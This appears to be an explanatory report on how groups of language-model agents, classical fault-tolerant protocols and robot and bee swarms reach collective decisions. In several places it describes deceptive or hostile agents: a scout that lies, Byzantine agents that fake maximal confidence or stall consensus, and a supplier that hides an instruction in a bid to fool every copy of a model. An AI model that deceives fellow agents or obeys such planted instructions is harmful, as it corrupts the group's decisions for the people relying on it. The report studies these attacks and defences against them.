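Changing the procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarized the best evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 4% to 80%, and two Gemini models rose above 70%. The company's agents could use the same procedure to choose a supplier, since it doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which facts are missing.

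Discussion may help less in larger groups. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than 1 point in groups of seven. But the tasks differed between group sizes, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

Anthropic ran its own hidden-profile test in August 2026, with 400 episodes per model. In each episode, a group of four agents chose between two job candidates, investments or properties. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups built on most of the models did worse than the 50% expected by chance, as one would expect when the shared facts favour the wrong option.

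The two sets of results differ on whether better models will solve this. Anthropic found that groups did better as the underlying model became more intelligent, but Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's score when it had all the facts and its score in a group. The Mythos 5 result at least shows that a group can do well without a special procedure.

### When one source lies

A group that learns to take a claim seriously even when only one member makes it becomes easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this separately by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts covering overlapping parts of that world sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the liar would eventually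 contradict the honest scouts.

The experiment compared each model with a rule that trusted every report equally and a rule that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the dishonest scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the dishonest scout's reports.

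Making agents more suspicious would help here, since the agent would stop believing the liar sooner. But it would hurt a hidden-profile group, where the decisive fact also comes from a single agent and nobody else can confirm it. If agent 5 says "B's price leaves out freight", a suspicious colleague cannot tell whether agent 5 read it in the bid or made it up to help supplier A. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effects.

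The two cases differ because the lying scout has a record of contradictions and an honest agent with a private fact does not. An agent that withdraws trust only from sources with such a record could do well in both tests, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic compares this to courts, which discount the testimony of people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents that meet for the first time have no record of each other, so a developer could have them cite the document behind each claim and let the others check it.

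Telling some agents to disagree is a crude way to add suspicion, so it can raise or lower accuracy. On three of Li and colleagues' tasks, giving one of four GPT-4.1 agents an adversarial role raised accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered accuracy from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which had been sharing their facts well.

### How small differences grow during a discussion

Discussion can also make a group's decision depend on details that should not matter. Shimao and colleagues found that deterministic five-agent committees often changed their decisions when a scenario was reworded. They also measured how such differences grow over 20 rounds of discussion. Their 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and a line of numbers showing how strongly it preferred each of the three options.

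The 20 versions of each scenario were the original, ten rewordings by an AI, and nine that changed only the layout. A person checked that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. A scenario's fragility is the share of versions that did not end in the most common decision. A fragility of 0.6 means that only 8 of the 20 versions ended in the most common decision. The most fragile scenarios were one each on health, income, speech and climate. Fragility was often lower when the agents gave a single independent judgement instead of discussing. The rewordings changed some agents' first answers, and discussion tended to magnify those changes.

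To follow this growth round by round, the researchers averaged the preferences of the five agents in each run and measured how far apart the runs were. If one committee's average is 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and another's is 40%, 40% and 20%, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. D(t) is the average distance over all pairs of runs at round *t*:

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖, summed over all pairs of runs i < j

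Here *R* is the number of runs, usually 20, and p̄ᵢ(t) is the average preference in run *i*. If the runs separate exponentially, D(t) grows in proportion to e^(λt) and doubles every ln 2 / λ rounds. The researchers estimated the growth rate λ by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. In the deterministic test, λ was positive in nearly all scenarios, so runs with different wordings of the same case generally moved further apart as the agents talked.

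### What made committees more or less stable

In a second experiment, the researchers compared committee designs using commercial models over the internet. They repeated an identical prompt at temperature 0, so the initial differences here came from variation that the providers' servers introduced. The table gives results for one scenario, about how to pay for health care. Its last two columns are derived from λ.

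| Committee | λ | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

By the end of the discussion, the distance between runs would have more than quadrupled in the least stable committee and less than doubled in the most stable. Some committees had roles, which gave each agent a concern to represent, such as welfare, rights or security, and made one agent the chair, whose job was to draw the arguments together. Assigning roles made the single-model committee less stable and the mixed one more stable, so instability did not simply increase with variety. Some of the difference may come from the particular models, since the single-model committees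 used only GPT-4.1-mini while the mixed ones added models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Different models make fewer correlated errors when they vote separately, but a mixed committee may give a less repeatable answer if it talks for 20 rounds. A company could get the benefit of mixing models and avoid this problem by having the agents vote after at most one exchange.

The chair was often a source of instability. In the health scenario, removing the chair's role slowed the divergence more than removing any other role. The effect was in the same direction in all five scenarios tested, but it was clear only in the health scenario and one on immigration. A plausible reason is that everyone reads the chair's summary, so a small change in it reaches the whole committee at once.

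Shortening the agents' memory also helped. Each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments. When Shimao and colleagues cut this to three, λ fell in all four scenarios they tried, and cutting it to one lowered λ in both scenarios where they tested it. This suggests that differences grow partly because agents keep responding to the same earlier arguments. In a hidden-profile task, however, an agent with a short memory may forget the one fact that matters.

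Shimao and colleagues say they have not proved these committees are chaotic. In physics, λ would be a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two almost identical starting points separate, and a positive value is a standard sign of chaos. Their λ is a practical index fitted to 18 rounds of discussion. Two committees' preferences also cannot be more than √2 apart, so the gap between them cannot keep growing exponentially.

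*Chaos in reason* (2026) shows another difficulty in an experiment on a single model that reasons step by step. After a tiny change to the model's internal state, the original and altered versions first produced the same tokens, and their internal states could even move closer together. Once one token differed, their internal states abruptly moved apart. Because text changes in discrete steps, it is hard to estimate one reliable rate of separation. The experiment also shows that this sensitivity does not require a group. Many changes to the text do not affect a group's decision. Of the 15 changed texts that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed through a committee's discussion, 11 altered neither the agents' preferences nor the outcome.

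Newer models may hold their positions more firmly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three agents debated 50 questions about political and social issues, using GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. With friendly instructions, 71–96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10–19% with hostile instructions. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had chosen at the start.

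If agents rarely change their minds, discussion is less likely to magnify small differences, but also less likely to correct mistakes. In the two-agent debates, agents mainly changed their minds when they strongly agreed with a reply that leaned against their own view. In that situation, they switched options every time if both agents were GPT-5.6 models, and 55% of the time if the two agents came from different companies.

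## Agreement protocols for groups with faulty or hostile members

Votes and discussions work only if every agent sees the same messages. If one of the company's five agents tells two colleagues "B" and the other two "C", the agents may count different totals, and the company could order the same part from two suppliers. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 1980, because databases and control systems often run on several computers that must act as one. They developed agreement protocols, also called consensus protocols, which are fixed rules for who sends what to whom and when each member may decide.

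A Byzantine member is one that may behave arbitrarily, including deceptively. The term covers a broken sensor, a robot that sends false readings to its swarm, and an agent secretly working for a supplier. An agent that openly promotes one option and never changes its position is a mild case.

### Agreement, validity and liveness

A protocol has to meet three requirements:

- Agreement: no two honest members settle on different values.
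- Validity: the value they settle on is an allowed one, such as a value that an honest member proposed.
- Liveness: every honest member eventually settles on something.

A group can easily meet two of these requirements and fail the third. Agents that always pick A, whatever the bids, agree and finish, but they may have picked something nobody proposed. Agents that each keep their own first choice finish with valid choices but disagree. Agents that never decide can't disagree or make an invalid choice, but they never order the part. Meeting all three requirements doesn't guarantee that the agents choose a good value.

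### Why three members cannot withstand one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem as a story about generals camped around a city. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals may be traitors, and the loyal ones do not know which. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

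Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, and one of them is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

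Adding a fourth general solves this. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and then obeys the majority of the three orders he knows about. If a traitorous commander sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, all three count two attacks and one retreat, so all attack. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 lies about it, Lieutenants 1 and 2 still count two attacks each.

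In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors. Suppose six generals could withstand two traitors. Then three generals could withstand one by each playing the parts of two of the six, since a single traitor would control only two parts. But three generals can't withstand one traitor, so six can't withstand two. The same argument, with each general playing *f* parts, shows that 3*f* generals can't withstand *f* traitors.

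The number of messages in the original protocol grows quickly because the protocol adds a round of relaying for each traitor. An order takes 9 messages with four generals and one traitor, 156 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals and three traitors. Later protocols need far fewer messages.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can compare orders and see that he is the traitor. They then follow a rule they fixed in advance, such as retreating when orders conflict. This method works with any number of traitors, although a group that then takes a majority vote still needs an honest majority, or 2*f* + 1 members for *f* traitors. Among language-model agents, signatures would stop one agent from misquoting another, but not from inventing a fact in its own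 message.

### When messages can take any length of time

The generals' protocol also requires that a lieutenant can tell when a message is missing, but on a real network the message may just be late. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered members that follow fixed rules, have no synchronized clocks, and exchange messages that may take any length of time. They proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision in such a group if even one member might crash. This holds even when nobody lies and every message eventually arrives.

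Fischer and colleagues' proof begins with a group choosing between 0 and 1. Some sets of starting votes lead to 0 and others to 1. If the votes are changed one at a time from a set of the first kind to a set of the second, at some point a single member's vote changes the outcome. If that member crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the two sets apart and must decide the same way in both. So for at least one of the sets, the votes alone did not settle the outcome. Fischer and colleagues then show that messages can always be delivered in an order that keeps the outcome unsettled, so the group can stay undecided forever.

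A group gets stuck only after a very unlucky sequence of delays, so this need not happen often in practice. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming a limit on delays, or by having members make random choices so that the group finishes with probability 1.

Such a limit is hard to set for language-model agents because their response times vary so much. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 work together on competition mathematics. The fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6 seconds. A minute without a response could therefore mean either that an agent has crashed or that it is still reasoning.

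### Whether language models can agree on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well agents reach agreement without a set protocol. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no stake in which number the group chose. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

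When no member is faulty, an ordinary program could solve this agreement task in one exchange by having everyone adopt the lowest starting number. The agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without hostile members. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-8B agents succeeded in 15.8% of runs, and agents using the larger Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4%.

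Most failed runs reached the time limit, so the agents lost liveness far more often than validity. They had no shared rule for choosing among equally good numbers and all moved at the same time, so an agent at 10 could switch to 30 just as the agent at 30 switched to 10. Even agents that held the same number had to notice that they agreed and vote to stop.

Merely warning agents that some members might be hostile made groups less likely to reach valid consensus. With Qwen3-14B, groups reached it in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it. Groups without the warning also took half as long to converge. This is probably because agents were asked to vote on stopping according to whether the honest agents had agreed. An agent that suspects some of the others can't tell whose numbers count, so it has a reason to continue.

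Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse, again mostly because runs timed out. The hostile agents were a weaker threat than the traitors in the generals' story, because they had to send everyone the same message. But the stopping rule gave them extra power. When three or four hostile agents refused to stop, the run could end early only if all eight honest agents voted to stop in the same round.

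### Classical problems on larger networks

Berdoz and colleagues tested only the two Qwen models, and the large gap between them suggests that stronger models might do much better. The closest evidence on this comes from *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on five standard problems from distributed computing. None of the agents is hostile, and each can exchange messages only with its direct neighbors, for a fixed number of rounds.

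- In consensus, all agents must choose 0 or all must choose 1.
- In leader election, exactly one agent must say that it is the leader.
- In coloring, each agent must join a different team from all its neighbors.
- In matching, neighbors must pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbors.
- In vertex cover, the agents must appoint coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare.

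The table shows how often four of the models solved each problem in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Coloring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 21% | 30% | 13% |

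The stronger models nearly always reached consensus, so not all language models fail as the Qwen groups did. But the stronger models had an easier task, because they chose between two values instead of among up to 16 starting numbers and did not have to decide when to stop. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the harder problems.

Performance fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 its success rate was close to zero on all five problems. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which fails the whole network if one agent is wrong. If each agent independently did its part correctly 95% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a network of 100 only 0.6%.

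The transcripts also show coordination failures. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbors. Agents usually believed what their neighbors told them, including false claims about the network.

Larger groups can still be safer when they don't need every member to comply. *Designing Generative Multi-Agent Systems for Collective Intelligence and Resilience* (Dao, 2025) found that adding agents improved accuracy and resistance to malicious members, although groups that talked in one shared chat were highly vulnerable.

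### Running the protocol in ordinary code

One remedy is to put a proven protocol in the agents' instructions. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tried this on three of the *AgentsNet* problems with 16 agents. A program that ran the algorithm directly solved every instance. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse, and giving them the full algorithm did not always help. On matching, their average error, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.03 with no guidance, 0.78 with short descriptions of the algorithm's parts, and 2.61 with the full algorithm. On coloring, the full algorithm reduced the error from 1.99 to 0.76.

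Running the protocol in ordinary code around the agents is more reliable. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, had 15 honest agents built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Before each agent read the others' proposals, a program removed the *f* lowest and *f* highest. If at most *f* members are hostile, any hostile number that remains must lie within the range of honest ones. Because it is hostile itself, at most *f* − 1 of the *f* numbers removed below it can be hostile, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same is true above it.

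With *f* set to 6, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs, whether there were zero, two or four hostile agents. Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two runs out of ten, respectively. The filter helped even when nobody was hostile, and the designer needed only an upper limit on the number of hostile agents. But the hostile agents pushed towards 0 and 50, which are the numbers the filter removes. As Anand and Pappas point out, a subtler attacker could propose numbers inside the honest range. The method also needs answers that a program can put in order, such as prices, so it would not work directly on a choice between suppliers A, B and C.

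Ruan and colleagues built Aegean, a system for agreeing on answers that come with reasoning. A leader collects answers from a majority of the agents, sends them out for revision, and repeats. Aegean accepts an answer only after enough agents have given it for several rounds in a row. In one example, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's reasoning. A system that stopped at the first majority would return 17, which is wrong. Aegean's agents can move on without waiting for the slowest member, which made it 1.2 to 20 times faster than other methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

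Aegean can tolerate agents that crash, but not agents that lie. Its guarantee that answers never get worse also depends on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues' own test casts doubt on this. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 3% to 54% after reading solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but 70% of those solutions had been right.

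A leader is also an easy target. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, notes that several hostile leaders in a row would force the group to keep starting over, and each attempt would need new calls to a model. Jo's design has no leader. Worker agents answer at the same time, and separate evaluator agents score the answers.

### Weighting agents by confidence

Another approach gives more weight to more confident agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, had each agent adopt a neighbor's answer if the neighbor was more confident. The group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. Agents stated their own confidence in one version, while in another a program trained on examples of right and wrong answers estimated it from the model's internal activity.

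In fully connected groups of seven, the second version reached 100% accuracy even when six of the agents were labeled "Byzantine". This doesn't contradict the limit of less than one-third, because the six agents were not hostile. They simply answered the questions using Llama 3 8B, an older model than the seventh agent's Llama 3.1 8B. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers had chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. The result shows that a program can sometimes pick out the better model, but not that the group can withstand a member that lies.

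*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with a hostile agent that gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The rest of the group was four agents built on GPT-5 and two on GPT-4o. On 30 common-sense questions, the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% in a fully connected group. Using a stronger model did not protect them, because the method required every agent to defer to the most confident one.

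Lee and colleagues instead have each agent score the answers it receives and discard the lowest-scoring ones before revising its own. With this method, the liar had almost no effect on the GPT-5 agents, which went from 83% to 82%. The extra scoring means that seven agents need 49 model calls for three rounds, compared with seven for a plain vote. If the agents share a blind spot, they may also all give the same mistake a high score.

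### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even a perfect protocol guarantees only that the honest members use the same value, not that the value is correct. Lamport and colleagues gave the example of missile defense, where a faulty radar may report a meaningless position. The protocol ensures that all the computers use the same position, even if it is wrong.

Agents can easily mistake agreement for evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 2,677 records of agent groups that reached a decision in a flawed way. Agents agreed too early in 1,913 of them, and in 1,053 they did so largely because others agreed, without checking the answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that some confidently agreed on false claims.

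Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes it harder to keep the number of faulty agents within the limit. A fault that every copy shares puts the group over the limit, however many agents it has.

Classical systems also assume that healthy computers produce the same output from the same input, so a computer with a different output must be faulty. But healthy language-model agents can read the same bids and choose different suppliers, and an agent that disagrees with the rest may be the only one that is right.

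A hostile supplier could exploit both weaknesses without controlling any of the agents. Seven agents can withstand two traitors, but if supplier A hides an instruction in its bid that fools one copy of the model, the same instruction may well fool all seven. The agents would then agree on A quickly and unanimously, and every message would be correctly signed.

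## How animal and robot swarms choose, and how size affects them

Agreement protocols require every member of a group to know who the others are, follow exact instructions and exchange many messages. Honeybees choose a new home without any of this, and engineers have adapted the bees' method for swarms of small, cheap robots. These robots follow such simple rules that researchers can often calculate how a swarm's choice depends on its size.

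### The best-of-n problem

*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* (Valentini, Ferrante and Dorigo, 2017) describes a general task in which a swarm of *N* robots must find the best of *n* options, such as building sites or routes. The robots have no leader, communicate only with robots nearby, and usually measure an option with some error. The swarm has decided once at least (1 − δ)*N* robots favor the same option, where the designer sets δ well below 0.5. With 100 robots and δ = 0.1, at least 90 must agree.

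Each option has a quality, which the robots measure, and a measurement time, which is the average time a robot needs to take one measurement. Measurement time can influence the swarm's choice even though no robot measures it. Some ants, for example, find the shorter of two paths to food without comparing the lengths, because they reinforce the shorter path's scent trail more often. If the best site is also the farthest away, however, its longer measurement time biases the swarm against it.

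When the options are equally good and equally easy to reach, the swarm can choose any of them but still has to choose one. Small random differences usually grow until they decide the outcome. When the options' quality may change later, designers often prefer a large majority to unanimity, because the remaining minority keeps exploring and may find something better.

### How honeybees choose a nest

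Towards the end of spring, about two-thirds of a honeybee colony leaves the nest with the queen and needs somewhere to live. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, describe how bees find a site:

1. Scouts search the surroundings and judge possible sites by traits such as size and how well hidden they are.
2. A scout that finds a promising site flies back and performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where it is. The better the site seems, the longer she dances, so more bees go to look, and some of them dance for it too.
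3. Bees that favor different sites can exchange stop signals. These prompt a bee to become neutral again and reassess. Researchers call this cross-inhibition.
4. When enough bees have gathered at one site, they form a quorum, and the swarm moves there together.

A quorum lets the bees decide without winning over every dissenter. A lower quorum speeds up the decision but makes it easier for early chance events to determine the outcome.

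List, Elsholtz and Seeley turned scouting and dancing into a model, which March-Pons and colleagues simplified for their robots. In each time step, a bee that isn't dancing starts to dance for site *j* with probability

pⱼ = (1 − λ)πⱼ + λfⱼ

Here πⱼ is the chance that a bee finds site j on its own, fⱼ is the share of bees already dancing for that site, and λ is how much the bees rely on one another. A bee dances longer for a better site.

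In one example, two sites are equally easy to find (πⱼ = 0.05 for both), but bees dance for ten steps if they favor the better site and five if they favor the worse one. If the bees ignore one another (λ = 0), about 29% end up dancing for the better site and 14% for the worse one. If they rely on one another half the time (λ = 0.5), the figures are 77% and 4%. Longer dances alone give the better site a lead of two to one, and imitation increases it to 17 to one. Imitation can't replace scouting, though, because if bees could only copy dances (λ = 1), no bee would start the first one.

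### Three rules for changing sides

Robots need a rule for responding to others that disagree with them. Under the voter rule, a robot copies one neighbor at random. Under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion among itself and several neighbors. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a rival opinion drops its own, then adopts the next opinion it hears. With any of these rules, designers can have robots advertise better options more often, as bees do.

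The voter rule leads to a simple equation. Let *x* be the share of robots that favor site A, and let q_A and q_B be the qualities of the two sites. If the robots mix freely, the message that a robot happens to pick is for A with probability

p = q_A x / (q_A x + q_B(1 − x))

In each round, every robot reconsiders once on average. Robots that favor B make up a share 1 − *x* of the swarm, and each switches with probability *p*. Robots that favor A make up a share *x*, and each switches with probability 1 − *p*. Subtracting the second flow from the first gives

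dx/dt = (1 − x)p − x(1 − p) = (q_A − q_B) x(1 − x) / (q_A x + q_B(1 − x))

This is a mean-field approximation, which describes the average behavior of a very large population in which any member can meet any other. If A is better, the right-hand side is positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, so A wins from any starting point in that range. If A is twice as good as B, its share rises from 50% to 90% in 3.8 rounds.

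For the majority rule, suppose each robot consults two neighbors. It then switches only if both disagree with it, so

dx/dt = (1 − x)p² − x(1 − p)²

With the same two sites, A's share now rises from 50% to 90% in only 2.5 rounds. But the right-hand side is negative when *x* is below 20%, so the swarm settles on the worse site if fewer than one robot in five favors the better one at the start. In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (2016), Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues used a fuller model that includes the time robots spend exploring, and also found that the majority rule is faster but less accurate than the voter rule.

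The rules differ most when the two sites are equally good. The voter equation then gives dx/dt = 0, so any split persists until chance shifts it. The majority equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), which pushes the swarm away from an even split as soon as one side leads. For cross-inhibition, let *a* and *b* be the shares that favor each site and *u* the share that is undecided. Equal numbers of robots leave the two camps, while undecided robots join each camp in proportion to its size, so the lead grows at the rate

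d(a − b)/dt = u(a − b)/(a + b)

Cross-inhibition therefore amplifies any lead as long as some robots are undecided. As with the majority rule, though, a small group struggles to grow even when it is right, because a robot has to hear the rival opinion twice before it changes sides, once to drop its old view and once to adopt the new one.

How often the robots interact also matters. In *Simple individual behavioural rules for improving the collective behaviours of robot swarms* (Talamali, 2020), simulated swarms of 200 robots using cross-inhibition often deadlocked when robots interacted rarely, and often picked a worse site when they interacted a lot. Swarms did better when each robot explored without advertising at first, then began advertising sooner if its site seemed good. With this method, when one site was best and five others were 50–90% as good, the swarm chose the best site in at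 least 93% of runs at every noise level tested.

### How chance decides in small swarms

A real swarm deviates randomly from the mean-field equation. When one of its *N* robots changes sides, the share of robots on each side changes by 1/*N*, and each round contains about *N* chances for this to happen. Random steps partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number. The typical random change in a round is therefore of order √*N* × 1/*N* = 1/√*N*.

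The table shows what this means for the voter rule when a swarm starts evenly split. The third column is for a site that is 10% better than the other, and the last is for two equal sites.

| Robots | Typical random change per round | Chance of choosing a site that is 10% better | Rounds to settle between equal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 62% | 6 |
| 100 | 7 points | 99% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | Almost 100% | 6,900 |

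The better site pulls the swarm towards it by only 2.4 points in the first round. With 100 robots, chance is about three times as strong as this in any one round, but the pull always acts in the same direction, so it nearly always wins in the end. With ten robots, the swarm often reaches unanimity by accident first. If r = q_A/q_B, the chance that the better site wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

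This has the same form as the formula for voting until one answer is *k* votes ahead. A swarm of *N* robots that starts evenly split behaves like a vote that requires a lead of *N*/2.

Larger swarms are more accurate, but under the voter rule they take far longer to choose between equal sites, because only chance can break the tie. Under cross-inhibition, a small lead doubles about every 1.4 rounds, so going from 100 robots to 10,000 adds only about five rounds to the decision.

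The equation can also fail in a large swarm if very few members favor one option. Suppose a single robot in a swarm of a million discovers a site that is 10% better than the one all the others favor. The better site wins only about 9% of the time, because the lone robot usually switches to the other site before it has recruited enough others. The equation predicts that the better site is certain to win.

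### Trials with real robots

Kilobots are robots 3.3 centimeters across that move on vibrating legs and exchange short infrared messages. Valentini and colleagues put 100 of them in an arena with a nest in the middle and a site at each end. One site was twice as good as the other, and half the robots initially favored each. A robot visited its preferred site, learned the site's quality from beacons there, and returned to the nest to advertise the site. Then it applied the majority rule, adopting the site favored by most of the group made up of itself and the neighbors it had just heard.

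Robots counted at most four neighbors in ten runs and at most 24 in the other ten. After 90 minutes, a large majority favored the better site in all 20 runs. The swarm was almost never unanimous, partly because some robots broke down or got stuck. Twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The test was also easy, because one site was twice as good as the other. Counting more neighbors made the swarm faster, and it reached 90% agreement in 55–69 minutes instead of 66–80.

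The mean-field equations correctly predicted the winner and the shape of the curve, but the robots took about three times as long as predicted, even after allowing for a delay at the start. Valentini and colleagues suspect that the robots did not mix freely because they got in each other's way. In another experiment with 100 Kilobots, the two sites were identical. According to *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026), that swarm stayed undecided for a long time, sensitive to random fluctuations, and then settled on one site.

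Crowding can cancel the benefit of adding robots. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) describes simulated robots that had to agree on whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Adding robots improved the decision until the gains leveled off, as in Condorcet's theorem, when the robots could pass through one another, but eventually made it worse when they got in each other's way. Having too few robots can also weaken agreement. In experiments with up to 35 Kilobots that accepted messages only from within 7 centimeters, March-Pons and colleagues found that strong agreement required enough robots and enough movement for information to cross the whole swarm.

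### When less communication helps

A swarm that has agreed on one option may later need to switch to a better one. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) started 50 Kilobots in agreement on a blue site of quality 0.6, then introduced a red site of quality 0.8. The robots used cross-inhibition and could estimate quality only roughly. When they heard only nearby robots, at least 80% of the swarm switched to red in all six runs. When every robot could hear every other, the swarm did not reliably switch.

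This happened because each robot acts on only one of the messages it receives. If one robot has found the red site, the other 49 favor blue, and everyone hears everyone, a blue robot picks the red message about 2.7% of the time. To change sides, it has to pick red twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.07%. If a blue robot near the discoverer hears just three neighbors, one red and two blue, it picks red 40% of the time, and twice in a row 16% of the time. Fewer robots hear the discoverer, but those that do are far more likely to switch to red, and they can then persuade their own neighbors.

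In simulations where the new site had a quality of 0.8 and the old one 0.7, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched to the new site. Very short communication ranges slowed the switch because robots seldom met, so an intermediate range was best. The usual mean-field equations don't capture this effect because they assume an infinite, fully connected swarm. Talamali and colleagues had to write new equations that included the swarm's size and density.

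The finding applies to robots that have noisy sensors and vote on what they hear. When robots only had to pass on news, it spread fastest when all the robots were connected to each other, and robots with perfect sensors did well without communicating. Language-model agents also agreed more easily when they had more links. A developer may therefore have to choose between a group that agrees quickly and one that can still change its decision.

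### Whether numbers make a swarm reliable

Engineers often argue that a swarm is reliable because it can lose a few members and carry on. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2006) pointed out that researchers assert this more often than they support it with analysis. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) tested the claim on ten wheeled robots that moved as a flock towards a beacon. No single robot could tell which direction the beacon was in, and the flock needed at least five working robots to move towards it.

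A robot that failed completely did little harm, because the others steered around it as an obstacle. The flock took 387 seconds on average to leave it behind, compared with an estimated 328 seconds if it had caused no delay. A robot whose motors failed but whose signals still worked delayed the flock much more. The others still treated it as part of the flock and kept turning back towards it, so they took 879 seconds to get away. With two such robots, the flock reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

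Bjerknes and Winfield used these results to estimate reliability in larger swarms. If a swarm needs at least *k* of its *N* robots, and each robot runs for an average time *M* before failing, the probability that enough of them are still working at time *t* is

R = Σ C(N, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to N, where s = e^(−t/M)

They set *k* at 90% of the swarm, because ten robots always recovered from one partial failure but not from two. They set *t* to the time the swarm needs to escape from a failed robot. A larger flock is wider and slower. Its diameter is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N, where *N* is the number of robots, so its escape time is proportional to *N*, at about 88 seconds per robot.

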